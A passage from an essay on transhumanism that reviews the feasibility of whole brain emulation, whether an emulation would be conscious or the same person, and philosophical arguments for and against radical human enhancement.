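Uploading is the most radical proposal for speeding up human thought. An uploaded mind would run as software, which its owner could speed up, back up or extend. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, notes that the later stages of transhumanist enhancement require either uploading or gradually replacing the nervous system with artificial parts.

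Someone who hopes to survive by uploading needs three claims to be true:

1. **Feasibility.** Engineers can build a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would.
2. **Consciousness.** The emulation would have experiences, so that there would be something it is like to be it.
3. **Identity.** The emulation would be the same person as the original.

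None of these claims follows from the one before. An emulation of a woman called Ann might talk and act exactly as she would without experiencing anything. Or it might be conscious but be a new person who remembers Ann's childhood and began to exist after Ann died. Chalmers's argument for human-level AI depends only on the feasibility claim. Someone who gave each claim a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give survival by uploading a 34 per cent chance.

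### From a brain to a program

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, divides the engineering problem into scanning the brain, translating the scans into a model, and running the model.

In the most developed method, technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, set it in resin and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. They photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each nerve cell, or neuron, from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and at how many points, called synapses. Programmers turn the map into a model by adding rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs, and they give the model a real or simulated body.

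A model can imitate a person without being an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none, because it would reproduce the processes in the brain that produce the answers. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) considers the hope that a superintelligent AI might one day reconstruct dead people from their writings, videos and medical records. The diary example counts against this hope, because many different brains could have left the same records.

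Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from whole brain regions down to quantum effects, and most experts at their workshop expected one of the first three levels in this table to be enough.

| What the model tracks | Calculations per second for a human brain (2008 estimate) |
|---|---|
| When each neuron fires, and how strongly it affects others | 10^18 |
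| Electric currents in the separate parts of each neuron | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10^25 |
| Individual molecules | 10^43 |

The fastest scientific supercomputers already exceed 10^18 calculations per second, which is enough to run the simplest of these models. If chemical concentrations matter, a simulation would need ten million times as much computing power.

Memory is a tighter limit than speed for the simple models. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of a mouse brain needs 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron. If human neurons needed the same amount, the 86 billion in a human brain would take up 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes, or the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 of the highest-memory AI chips of 2025. AI companies already run far larger clusters, but the chips would also have to exchange signals fast enough. Getting the data to put in the model is a harder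 problem.

### From a fly to a human

| Nervous tissue | Neurons | Compared with a human brain | First complete wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | 1 in 290 million | 1986 |
| Adult fruit fly brain | 139,255 | 1 in 620,000 | 2024 |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | about 120,000 | 1 in 720,000 | 2025, mostly uncorrected |
| Whole mouse brain | about 70 million | 1 in 1,200 | none yet |

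The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains 523 million synapses, about ten times as many as the whole fly brain. Researchers have also imaged about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, or 0.00007 per cent of a human brain. They identified about 16,000 cells but had fully checked only 104.

The cost of mapping a brain is falling quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues put it at about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map and about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that a mouse map would take up to 17 years and need $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading alone. The essay estimates that about five years and $100 million would now be enough. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size,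 which makes its connections visible to cheaper light microscopes. They can also label each neuron with its own combination of proteins, and AI can do much of the proofreading.

If that forecast is right and costs rise in proportion to neuron count, a human map would cost about $120 billion. If they rise with brain volume, which seems more likely for imaging, it would cost nearly $300 billion. The images would take up 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes, or about 16 to 22 million terabytes with the best compression that Zanichelli and colleagues report. These costs are enormous but not absurd, since four American technology companies planned to spend more than twice the higher sum in 2026 alone. But the estimates depend on a forecast for a mouse map that nobody has made yet.

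### What a wiring map leaves out

Even a complete map of the brain would not be enough to simulate it. Two synapses can look alike under a microscope but pass on signals of different strengths. Learning changes those strengths, and chemicals that spread between cells can alter how a whole circuit responds.

Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, and about ten complete maps now exist, but nobody has built a faithful emulation of the worm. The OpenWorm project, which started in 2011, has a simulated worm that crawls but can't yet find food by smell, seek a comfortable temperature or learn. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, reproduces the animal's zigzag movement toward food. Another model, trained on recordings from 284 worms, predicts their neural activity for about 20 seconds at most.

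The obstacle to simulating the worm's 300 neurons is a lack of measurements of what they do, not a lack of computing power. The best recordings from freely moving worms cover about half of the nervous system. One team stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't travel as the wiring implied, partly because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their synapses. The worm has more than 300 kinds of neuropeptides, which are one class of these chemicals.

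The failure to emulate the worm is good evidence that an emulation won't follow soon after a map, but it doesn't show that emulation is impossible. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, and many of the tools for measuring a worm's neurons are recent. Most worm neurons also send graded signals instead of the all-or-nothing pulses common in larger brains, so some lessons from the worm may not apply to those brains.

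Fruit flies provide more encouraging evidence. A 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues combined the fly's wiring with one simple rule for every neuron, which adds up incoming signals and fires when they reach a threshold. When the modellers activated the virtual fly's sugar sensors, activity spread to the neuron that extends its feeding tube, as it does in a real fly. They then tested the model's predictions by switching on the same neurons in living flies, and some held while others failed, according to Troitsky Variant's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026). Wiring therefore carries a good deal of information about function, at least for built-in behaviour such as feeding.

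In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body, and its chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The video showed a fly walking to food, cleaning itself and eating. But the brain model only chose among a few actions, while separate software, already trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The critique *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more careful. It says that learning and hormonal changes are largely missing, and that the result doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

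Later maps include the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which Eon's model lacked. A map of a male fly has over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and hobbyists soon connected it to video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) reports that most of these demonstrations with public code had no full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration said that it was trained on a single track and couldn't play others.

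The activity of larger brains is also hard to record. Researchers can take years to slice up a dead brain, but they have to record its activity while the animal is alive, and the best recordings in mice cover about 1 per cent of the neurons. Anyone emulating a person would therefore have to infer what most of the neurons did from their structure and chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how to do this in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both structure and activity, and then applying the method to mammals. This is a sensible plan, but nobody has made it work yet, even in the worm.

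The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls human emulation a matter of "when, not if" and expects it in a few decades, as does Asimov Press. Chalmers doubts it will come within decades but sees no obstacle that would last for centuries. When the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield objected that neurons constantly adapt, he answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that a more detailed simulation can include the adaptation too. A forecast of a few decades depends on somebody soon learning to read function from structure. An emulated worm that correctly predicted how a particular living worm would learn, in tests its builders hadn't seen, would be far better evidence for such a forecast than another video. The Carboncopies foundation, which promotes brain emulation, asked for agreed tests of this kind after Eon's announcement.

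### Would an emulation be conscious?

An emulation could pass every such test and leave the question of consciousness open, because the tests measure only activity and behaviour. According to functionalist theories, anything organised in the right way is conscious, whatever it is made of. Biological theories hold that consciousness requires living tissue, or at least some physical property that a program lacks. Chalmers defends functionalism with a thought experiment about a man called Dave:

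1. For every part of the brain that matters to thought, engineers could make an artificial part that responds to every input just as the original did.
2. Suppose they replace the parts of Dave's brain one at a time. Each new part does the old one's job, so Dave behaves as he would have anyway, and he keeps saying that he is conscious.
3. His consciousness must either vanish suddenly, fade gradually or remain.
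4. It won't vanish suddenly. If replacing one part made it vanish, engineers could replace that part in smaller pieces, until Dave's whole inner life depended on a single neuron or less.
5. It won't fade. Dave would be losing colours or sounds while functioning perfectly and believing that nothing had changed.
6. So it remains, and the fully artificial Dave is conscious.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is demanding because it requires perfect substitutes. The fly model falls short of this, since all its neurons have the same threshold. An emulation good enough to fool Dave's friends might still lack something that consciousness requires, and the argument wouldn't apply to it.

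The fifth premise is also open to doubt, because people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients who go blind through brain damage insist that they can see. Chalmers could answer that their damaged brains also reason badly, while Dave's reasoning is intact. But engineers have designed the new parts to make Dave say "nothing has changed" whether or not his experience is fading, so his saying it is no evidence either way. The premise rests on the intuition that a rational person couldn't be so mistaken about his own mind. Chalmers finds fading very implausible, but he accepts in his reply to critics that it is logically possible.

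John Searle's objection comes from a thought experiment he published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows an English rulebook for answering Chinese messages. His answers convince people outside that he is fluent, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding, since the man runs one and doesn't understand. Critics reply that the whole system of man, rules and notes might understand Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese, though critics can reply that the system, now inside the man's head, might still understand it.

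Searle also compared a simulated brain to a simulated storm, which doesn't make anything wet. Chalmers agrees about the storm but points out that a simulated computer does compute. They disagree about whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like computing, so neither comparison can settle the question.

In 1992 Searle himself discussed replacing a brain with silicon chips. In one version, the patient feels his sight failing and wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice calmly say that he sees a red object. This avoids the fifth premise, because the patient notices the change. But his remaining neurons receive the same signals as before and work as they always did, so it is hard to see what in his brain could produce the new, horrified thought.

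Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, gives a more precise reason to reject Chalmers's conclusion. It holds that consciousness depends on how much a system's physical parts influence one another as a single whole. An ordinary computer chip has very little of this integration, whatever program it runs. So an emulation on ordinary computers would have almost no consciousness, even if it behaved exactly like Dave. Artificial neurons wired like his brain might be as conscious as he is.

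Chalmers treats replacing neurons with circuits inside the skull the same as replacing them with processes on a distant computer that exchange radio signals with the remaining neurons. If integrated information theory is right, this difference determines whether the result is conscious. The theory is very controversial, and over a hundred researchers signed a letter in 2023 calling it pseudoscience. But no rival theory has general support.

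Chalmers also says that nobody knows how neurons could produce consciousness, so our ignorance about how silicon could do so is no special reason to doubt that it can. But the two cases aren't quite equal, because each of us knows of one conscious brain and nobody knows of a conscious computer. The replacement argument makes it plausible that an exact set of artificial neurons would be conscious. It gives less support to the claim that a program on ordinary hardware would be, and most plans for uploading involve such a program. An experiment probably couldn't settle whether an emulation is conscious, because both sides expect the same behavior from it.

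### Would it be the same person?

Chalmers uses an example to show that being conscious wouldn't make the emulation the same person as the original. A molecule-for-molecule twin of Dave would have the same kinds of experience as Dave, but if someone killed Dave, the twin's survival wouldn't mean that Dave was still alive.

The problem is clearest if the scan leaves the original unharmed. Suppose Dave is scanned on Monday and a computer starts running an emulation of him. Chalmers calls the two BioDave and DigiDave. By Friday they have different memories and perhaps different opinions. It seems obvious that BioDave is Dave, with Dave's house and marriage, and that DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is only a copy when BioDave lives, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could make DigiDave the same person as Dave.

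The main theories of personal identity deal with this case differently:

| View | What survival requires | If the scan destroys the original | If the original lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | The same living brain or body | Dave dies | Dave is BioDave |
| Psychological | Continuing memories and character, with the right causes | Dave survives as DigiDave | Both have a claim to be Dave |
| Closest continuer | Being the later person most closely related to Dave | Dave survives as DigiDave | Dave is BioDave |
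| Parfit's | Identity isn't what matters, only psychological continuity | What matters survives | What matters survives twice |

Defenders of the psychological view can't claim that both men are Dave. If they were, BioDave and DigiDave would be the same person, yet one could be asleep while the other was awake. Defenders can add that a person survives only if there is no rival candidate, which leads to something like the closest-continuer view. But then Dave's survival depends on events that have nothing to do with DigiDave. If a technician forgot to turn on the part of the machine that destroys the original, the same program running in the same computer would not be Dave.

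The philosopher Derek Parfit avoided this result in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by rejecting the assumption that identity is what we should care about. He discussed a machine that makes a replica, on Mars, of a traveller on Earth. He thought that having a replica was about as good as ordinary survival, even if the traveller on Earth was about to die. If a doctor tells BioDave on Friday that he will die that night, Parfit's view implies that nearly everything he cared about for himself will go on in DigiDave. Most people would probably still be terrified. Parfit would say that their fear depends on a false belief in a deeper fact about who they are. He may be right, but his view offers less than many people want from uploading, because it makes survival less important without showing that uploading would provide it.

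Chalmers also argues that a person could survive uploading. Suppose engineers replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months, and he stays conscious throughout. He seems to be the same person after each month, so he should be the same person at the end. If not, either one month's replacement killed him or he died gradually without anyone noticing. The same process could take hours, minutes or seconds. There seems to be no speed at which it would start to kill him, so perhaps he would survive instant replacement too.

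The same form of argument would prove that a man with a full head of hair is bald, by removing one hair at a time. Identity might come in degrees, or it might depend on going through the intermediate stages. A ship whose owners replace one plank a year is plausibly still the same ship, while an exact copy built elsewhere is a new one. Chalmers thinks the appeal to intermediate stages is the pessimist's best reply. His own instinct is that he would survive uploading, but he says he would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain to do it. He is fairly confident of survival only if the replacement is gradual.

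Susan Schneider, a philosopher of mind, rejects both kinds of uploading. With Joseph Corabi she argued in 2012 that a person, like other objects, must follow a continuous path through space. Dave can't be in Australia at one moment and in an American computer the next without passing through the places in between. Chalmers answered that Yale University moved from one town to another in the eighteenth century, and could have done so the instant a decree was issued. The example shows that some things can jump, but a university is partly a legal arrangement, and no decree can move a person. To win the point, Schneider still has to show that people are more like animals than like institutions or databases, and the biological and psychological views already disagree about that.

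Corabi and Schneider think gradual uploading faces the same problem, because at some moment the computer must assemble the data into a working mind. They add that engineers could send the data to two computers, and one person can't be two. Chalmers says they have misunderstood the procedure. Each artificial neuron joins a brain that is already working, so there is no moment of assembly, and a second copy that doesn't affect the brain is only a backup. This seems a good answer for replacement inside the skull. If engineers did split Dave into two independent minds, that would raise a puzzle about splitting, but surgically dividing his brain would raise the same puzzle.

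Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive uploading. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 38 per cent thought a traveller would survive a machine that rebuilt him from new matter, and 31 per cent thought he would die. In a 2020 survey, about 27 per cent thought a person would survive having their brain replaced with a digital emulation, and 54 per cent thought the person would die. These results don't settle the question, but they make it hard to justify destroying a healthy brain in the confident belief that its owner will survive in a computer.

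The arguments for survival also apply poorly to existing brain-mapping methods. Chalmers's case is strongest for gradual replacement of neurons in a living person, but the worm, fly and mouse maps all come from slicing dead tissue. Nobody can yet replace even one neuron in a living human brain with a working artificial equivalent, and gradual uploading would require 86 billion such replacements.

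## Whether radical enhancement would be good

Even if longer lives, cleverer minds and uploading all became safe and affordable, people would still have to decide whether they wanted them. Opponents of transhumanism fear that enhanced people would lose something valuable, or that everyone else would suffer. Transhumanists answer that nobody yet knows how good a life can be.

### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

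Bostrom (2008) develops that answer most fully in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. He calls a being posthuman if its health, intellect or emotional capacity goes far beyond what any human can reach without new technology. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people now alive. The second claim is harder to defend. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs, but if someone replaced Bloggs's memories and personality with Haydn's, Bloggs would probably cease to exist.

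Bostrom draws his evidence from what people want, especially those best placed to judge. Many people say they would like to live to 85 or 90, but in a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41 per cent wouldn't give up any time in exchange for excellent health. Stated wishes are also unstable. In one survey, only 27 per cent wanted to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64 per cent said living that long would be worth it even if they had to diet, exercise and avoid alcohol. On intellectual enhancement, Bostrom thinks that gifted musicians are at least as keen to improve as people with no ear for music. If every gain within the human range is worth having, it would be odd if gains stopped being worth having exactly where that range ends.

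The patients' choices show that another year is usually worth having at 90, but they don't come close to showing that it would be at 900. The point about musicians is anecdotal, as Bostrom says, and some people may have become skilled because they were already unusually keen to improve.

What people want can also differ from what is good for them. Bostrom considers a theory on which something is valuable for a person if she would value it when perfectly rational, fully informed and fully acquainted with it. Nobody is acquainted with posthuman life, so he presents his argument as one that further evidence or reflection could defeat. Enhancement might also alter the values by which a person later assesses it, a problem Blackford (2021) discusses in *Destiny and Desire* as "transformative choice". If a drug made everybody who took it love the drug, their approval would be poor evidence that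 it was good for them. The requirement of perfect rationality is meant to rule out such cases, but we would need some way to tell whether a person approves of enhancement because she is better informed or because it changed her values.

Bostrom's other argument compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and the sea. It would be strange for the tribe to assume that everything worth having was in the valley, and Bostrom thinks it equally strange to assume that the best possible lives all fit within present human capacities. This makes it quite plausible that some posthuman lives would be better than any of ours. But Bostrom agrees that others would be wretched, and we would need some reason to think that enhancement would lead to the better ones. He also sets aside costs, risks and effects on society, which are most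 of what his opponents worry about.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006) suggest in *The Reversal Test* that much of the opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is what we already have. They cite a survey in which two groups of Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of reliability and price. One group had a much more reliable supply than the other. In that group, about 60 per cent wanted to keep their service, and only 6 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58 per cent wanted to keep the unreliable service and 6 per cent preferred the reliable one.

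Their test for this bias applies to someone who thinks that safely raising everyone's intelligence would have bad consequences overall. We ask her whether lowering it would have good ones. If she thinks lowering it would also be bad, she is committed to saying that present intelligence is at a local optimum, better than any level slightly above or below it. Very few points on a typical curve are local optima, so she needs to explain why we happen to be at one. If she can't, we have reason to suspect bias.

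Sometimes there is a good reason to leave a trait as it is. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would have to replace clothes, cars and doorways. Evolution may have brought the human heart close to its best size. Bostrom and Ord doubt that it did the same for intelligence, because evolution selected for reproduction rather than a good life, and because larger brains needed more food when food was scarce and made births more dangerous. Both of those constraints matter much less now.

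Their double reversal test is a story in four steps:

1. A poison enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the effect, so people should take it.
2. Years later, the poison is about to disappear. Because the therapy is permanent, everyone will become cleverer than people were before the poison.
3. It would be absurd to add new poison to the water to prevent this.
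4. But the result is the same as if people had taken the therapy when there was no poison, so that would have been good too.

Anyone who accepts the third step has already weighed the risks and the costs of adjusting to a cleverer population. I find no obvious place to get off for a modest increase

 in intelligence.

A large increase could be harmful even if a small one would help. Suppose the best average IQ were 130, and things got worse equally fast on either side of it. Going from 100 to 110 would then be an improvement, but going to 200 would leave people worse off than staying at 100. In a footnote, Bostrom and Ord accept that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. They also imagine a long series of poisonings and therapies that leaves people far cleverer than today, and challenge opponents to say where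 it should have stopped. But an opponent who can't name the point may still reasonably think that there is one. Under these tests, people who oppose change in both directions have to explain why, but the tests don't settle whether radical enhancement would be good.

In a 2015 article in *Ethics*, the philosopher Jacob Nebel objected that a preference for the status quo can be rational. He drew on G. A. Cohen's view that we have reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists, even if we could replace it with something slightly better. For example, few parents would swap their child for a somewhat more delightful one. Someone who thinks this way about human nature can oppose both raising and lowering intelligence without believing that the present level is the best. The objection is much stronger if enhancement destroys what we have than if it adds to it.

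The philosopher Susan Levin disputes an earlier step in the reasoning in *Posthuman Bliss* (2021), which Martinelli's *An Aristotelian Resistance Against Transhumanism* (2022) describes as a challenge to transhumanism as a whole worldview. She argues that transhumanists pick out certain capacities, above all cognition, and want to raise them as far as possible. On her broadly Aristotelian view, reason, emotion and character work together, so more of one doesn't necessarily make a better person or a better life. She also objects to the suggestion that enhancement might be a moral duty, an idea she thinks fits badly with liberal democracy.

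Bostrom can reply that he includes emotion and admits that it overlaps with cognition. But Levin's point suggests a good answer to the reversal test. Perfect memory might be bad for people who can't let go of a grudge, and a worse memory would be bad for them too. Their memory would then be at a local optimum as long as nothing else changed, even though they would be better off with both a better memory and a more forgiving temper. This is a reason to be suspicious of raising one capacity by itself, but it doesn't show that every combination beyond the human range would be worse than what we have.

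### Dignity, equality and the design of children

Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, argued in a 1997 essay on cloning that deep revulsion can express wisdom that people cannot put into words. If so, widespread revulsion at remaking human beings is a reason not to do it. But many people once felt the same about interracial marriage, and Kass conceded that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once disgusted them. It seems best to treat revulsion as a reason to look for a harm, and to give it less weight if nobody finds one.

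Kass also thinks human dignity depends partly on how we live within natural limits, including ageing and death. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) answers that posthumans could have dignity too, and that societies can welcome new technology while protecting human rights and individual choice. The Council's own report on enhancement shows how hard it is to defend the present limits. After listing problems with much longer lives, the Council's members said they wouldn't want to shorten the present lifespan but didn't consider it ideal either. Bostrom and Ord complain that the report dropped the subject just when it had reached their question.

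Francis Fukuyama's argument in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) is about equality:

1. People have equal rights because they share a human nature.
2. Radical enhancement would give some of them a different nature.
3. So it would destroy the basis of equal rights.

The best reply is to deny the first premise. Equal rights could rest on abilities such as reasoning, suffering and making plans, and everyone above some threshold could have full rights. Einstein had no more right to life than a man who failed school mathematics. Posthumans and ordinary people would likewise have the same rights if both were above the threshold. This answers Fukuyama's argument about what justifies equality, but the political worry that posthumans might not respect that justification is harder to dismiss.

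Michael Sandel is more concerned with parents, who he thinks should accept their children as gifts. He thinks choosing a child's traits expresses a drive for mastery that damages this attitude. He also fears an explosion of responsibility, because people could be blamed for lacking any talent that their parents might have bought. Gordon (2024) concludes in *Cognitive enhancement, hyperagency, and responsibility explosion* that defenders of enhancement can answer this fear. In 2025 Gordon and three colleagues considered the related worry that moral improvement through psychedelics, virtual reality or AI is a less valuable achievement.

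Sandel may well pass the reversal test, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge, because he thinks parents already control their children too much. But parents can love the child they have and still want to improve her prospects, as they do when they vaccinate her or pay for piano lessons. His argument is a good warning against treating a child as a project, but it applies much less to an adult who wants to enhance herself.

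Jürgen Habermas gives a more precise account of how genetic design could wrong a child:

1. To live as a free and equal person, she must be able to see herself as the author of her own life.
2. Parents who choose her genes build their own intentions into her body.
3. She can argue with her upbringing and reject it, but she can't argue with her genome.
4. So she can't see herself as the author of her life, or as her parents' equal.

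A child whose genes are left to chance can't choose or contest them either, though. A better memory or a stronger immune system would also help her in almost any life she chose, including one her parents disliked. Agar defended such enhancements in *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), provided they widen a child's options. Habermas's objection remains strong when parents select for a particular life, for example by giving a daughter an overwhelming desire to play the violin.

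### Would a very long life become tedious?

In a 1973 essay, Bernard Williams discussed Elina Makropulos, a character in a play who has taken an elixir of life and is 342 years old. She has been 42 for three centuries, everything bores her, and she refuses another dose. Williams thought that any endless life would face a similar problem:

1. A person has reason to go on living only if she has desires that make life worth continuing, such as finishing a book or raising a child.
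2. If her character stays the same, she will eventually satisfy or exhaust these desires.
3. If her character changes enough to give her new ones, the future life will no longer be hers in the way that matters to her.
4. So an endless life would become either tedious or someone else's.

John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that many pleasures are repeatable. Unlike a crossword, music, friendship and good food can be enjoyed again and again, provided some time passes in between. The third premise is doubtful too. Walter Glannon argued that nobody could remain the same person for much more than 200 years, because memories and plans don't reach that far. Bostrom points out that a toddler has no plans for middle age and a middle-aged woman remembers nothing of being a toddler, yet it is good for toddlers to grow up.

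Williams's conclusion is also about living forever. A life of 1,400 years, the figure in Bostrom's 2026 calculation, would still end, and someone who got bored after 300 could stop taking the treatment. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler claims instead that our values depend on our being mortal. Blackford reports that Niko Kolodny replied by asking why we shouldn't prefer an eternal life to a recognisably human one. That question is hard to answer when we have only lived human lives, but few of the things people value seem to depend on dying at 80 in particular.

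### Agar's case against radical enhancement

Agar accepts more of the transhumanist case than the other critics do. He favours moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to the present human range, and rejects radical enhancement. His benchmarks for the top of that range, according to Blackford, include Einstein's intellect and Usain Bolt's speed. García-Barranquero and Alonso Fernández (2025), in *Differentiating Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, likewise treat making people better as a separate project from transhumanism. Agar's main argument runs:

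1. Whether a change would be good for me depends on what I value now.
2. Much of what I value depends on having roughly human abilities.
3. Radical enhancement would make those things seem trivial to me.
4. So by my present values it would be a loss, even if my enhanced self were delighted.

*Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (Agar 2014) uses the examples of love for a spouse and a lifelong passion for Jane Austen. It argues that we care about Austen because of what she tells us about human beings, and that a posthuman might find her as dull as we would find a novel about the social life of hens. *Weak transhumanism* (Brennan 2023) describes a similar argument about sport and science. On this argument, we enjoy a great sprint partly because we can imagine running it, and we care about scientific theories partly because we can hope to understand them.

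Agar doesn't think posthumans would be inferior. In the letter he says that chimpanzees aren't inferior either, but his values still give him good reason not to become one. This makes it difficult to refute his argument by describing how wonderful posthuman life would be.

In his best reply, Bostrom compares becoming posthuman to growing up. A child who loves her toys will lose interest in them, but we don't think she should stay a child. Agar answers that most children want to grow up, so the judgement of their future adult selves has authority over them. An adult who doesn't want to become posthuman can reject the authority of a posthuman self.

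That is a fair answer, but it makes the conclusion depend on what each person wants. Blackford agrees that we have to choose by our present values, and adds that those values usually include some openness to change. For someone who cares most about understanding physics, the first premise may count in favour of radical enhancement. Agar thinks radical enhancement would be irrational for the vast majority of people. He may be right, but he would need evidence about their priorities to show it.

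The third premise is also uncertain. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, supports Agar by observing that few people enjoy picking lice out of one another's hair, as chimpanzees do. But none of us grew up enjoying it, whereas a posthuman who had once been human would remember what Austen meant to her. Plenty of adults still love the books they read at ten.

The argument is also limited mainly to changes in the mind. Agar says in the letter that it gives no grounds for rejecting radical life extension.

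### Gradual change and free choice

John Danaher, to whom Agar addressed the letter, had asked why people couldn't become posthuman gradually, with each stage closely connected to the one before. Agar replied that dementia is bad even when it comes on slowly. He is right, but this shows only that a gradual route doesn't make a bad outcome good. Dementia takes away abilities the patient values and gives her nothing in return. A woman who gained abilities over many years could judge each step by her values at the time, and stop if she noticed she was losing interest in her husband.

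Even if she approved every step, she could become someone she would have refused to become at the start. Suppose each step replaced a random 5 per cent of the things she cared about. After 50 steps, she would have kept about 8 per cent of her original concerns. But an ordinary woman whose concerns changed by 5 per cent a year would keep no more of hers between the ages of 20 and 70, and we don't usually regard her life as a disaster. Gradual loss of old concerns therefore can't be what makes enhancement bad. It has to matter which concerns she loses, and whether she could have kept them.

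Bostrom lists conditions that would help her keep them. Her new abilities would add to her old ones, she would freely choose each step, she could still use her old abilities, including her ability to enjoy Austen, and she would keep her memories and many of her desires and relationships. Nobody knows whether a technology could meet these conditions while making her far more intelligent, so Agar's objection could be correct for some kinds of enhancement and wrong for others.

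Brennan proposes a programme of small steps, which he calls weak transhumanism. Each generation would add a moderate enhancement, after a public debate and with the option of stopping. No one would experience a radical change, though people many generations later would be radically enhanced by our standards. If the only available next step were radical, Brennan would stop there. Most transhumanists would find this programme disappointing, since they would die long before it produced radically enhanced people. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* reaches a similar conclusion from the worry that a person might not survive radical enhancement. It argues that the obvious answers to this worry either fail or make transhumanism much less radical and less appealing.

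Brennan's programme has a problem that he doesn't fully address. To keep each change moderate for the person who undergoes it, later generations would have to receive some enhancements before birth or in infancy, when they have no settled identity to lose but also can't consent. The programme avoids Agar's objection by giving up much of the voluntary choice, which makes it open to Habermas's objection.

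Brennan also concedes that humanity as a whole might lose something even if no individual did. People today care far less about the lives of *Homo erectus* than about those of the ancient Greeks, and our descendants might care as little about us as we do about *Homo erectus*. He thinks progress is worth this loss, but a reader who shares Cohen's attachment to existing things may disagree.

Agar gives many people a good reason to refuse sudden radical enhancement, but a much weaker reason to refuse a series of small, reversible enhancements that they choose themselves. He gives them no reason to stop other people who want those smaller enhancements from having them, unless those people become dangerous.

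### Danger to people who stay unenhanced

Agar thinks radical enhancement might harm people who are not enhanced. As Brennan explains his argument, we already recognise three levels of moral status, with rocks having none, sentient animals some, and persons the most. Beings with much greater minds might have, or claim, a fourth and higher level. Humans experiment on animals for the sake of persons, and posthumans might likewise experiment on humans for their own sake. Bronstein describes a version that involves only longer lives, in which people with far more years to lose test their treatments on people with fewer. On a crude count of years, saving one person with 1,400 years ahead of her would outweigh saving 34 people with 40 years each.

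We don't now sacrifice one person just because another would benefit more. Doctors don't take organs from a man of 80 to save a child, although the child has far more life ahead. The threshold view of rights explains why, and it would protect unenhanced people too. *The harms of status enhancement could be compensated or outweighed*, a published response to Agar, argues for the claim in its title. But a benefit to posthumans doesn't compensate the people they harm, who might have no power to demand compensation.

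Free choice doesn't solve this problem, because the people at risk are the ones who chose not to enhance. Gradual change helps somewhat, because it gives everyone time to foresee problems and pass laws while the two groups are still nearly equal. But if some communities refused every step, as the Amish refuse much modern technology, the gap would eventually be as wide as after a sudden leap. Brennan accepts this and replies that no technology has ever needed everyone's agreement. That is true of mobile phones, but refusing a phone doesn't put anyone's basic rights at risk, as refusing enhancement might.

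The sociologist James Hughes hopes that humans, posthumans and apes will live under common laws based on personhood. In IEET's *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, he and Bostrom agree that a threat to liberal democracy would be a reason to limit genetic enhancement, but they dispute how the critics weigh the danger. Bostrom and Ord add that cleverer people might protect everyone from pandemics and other disasters. Neither side can estimate how likely these harms and benefits are. Agar would place the burden of proof on those who want radical enhancement, which seems reasonable for a change that could give one group permanent power over another, but less so for a modest gain in memory or health.

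### Who would get it

Enhancement could make the world less fair even without any cruelty. If it is expensive, the rich will get it first. Their advantages will help them earn more and buy the next enhancement, and if the changes are genetic, their children will inherit them. Critics conclude that enhancement would do more harm than good unless everyone had access to it.

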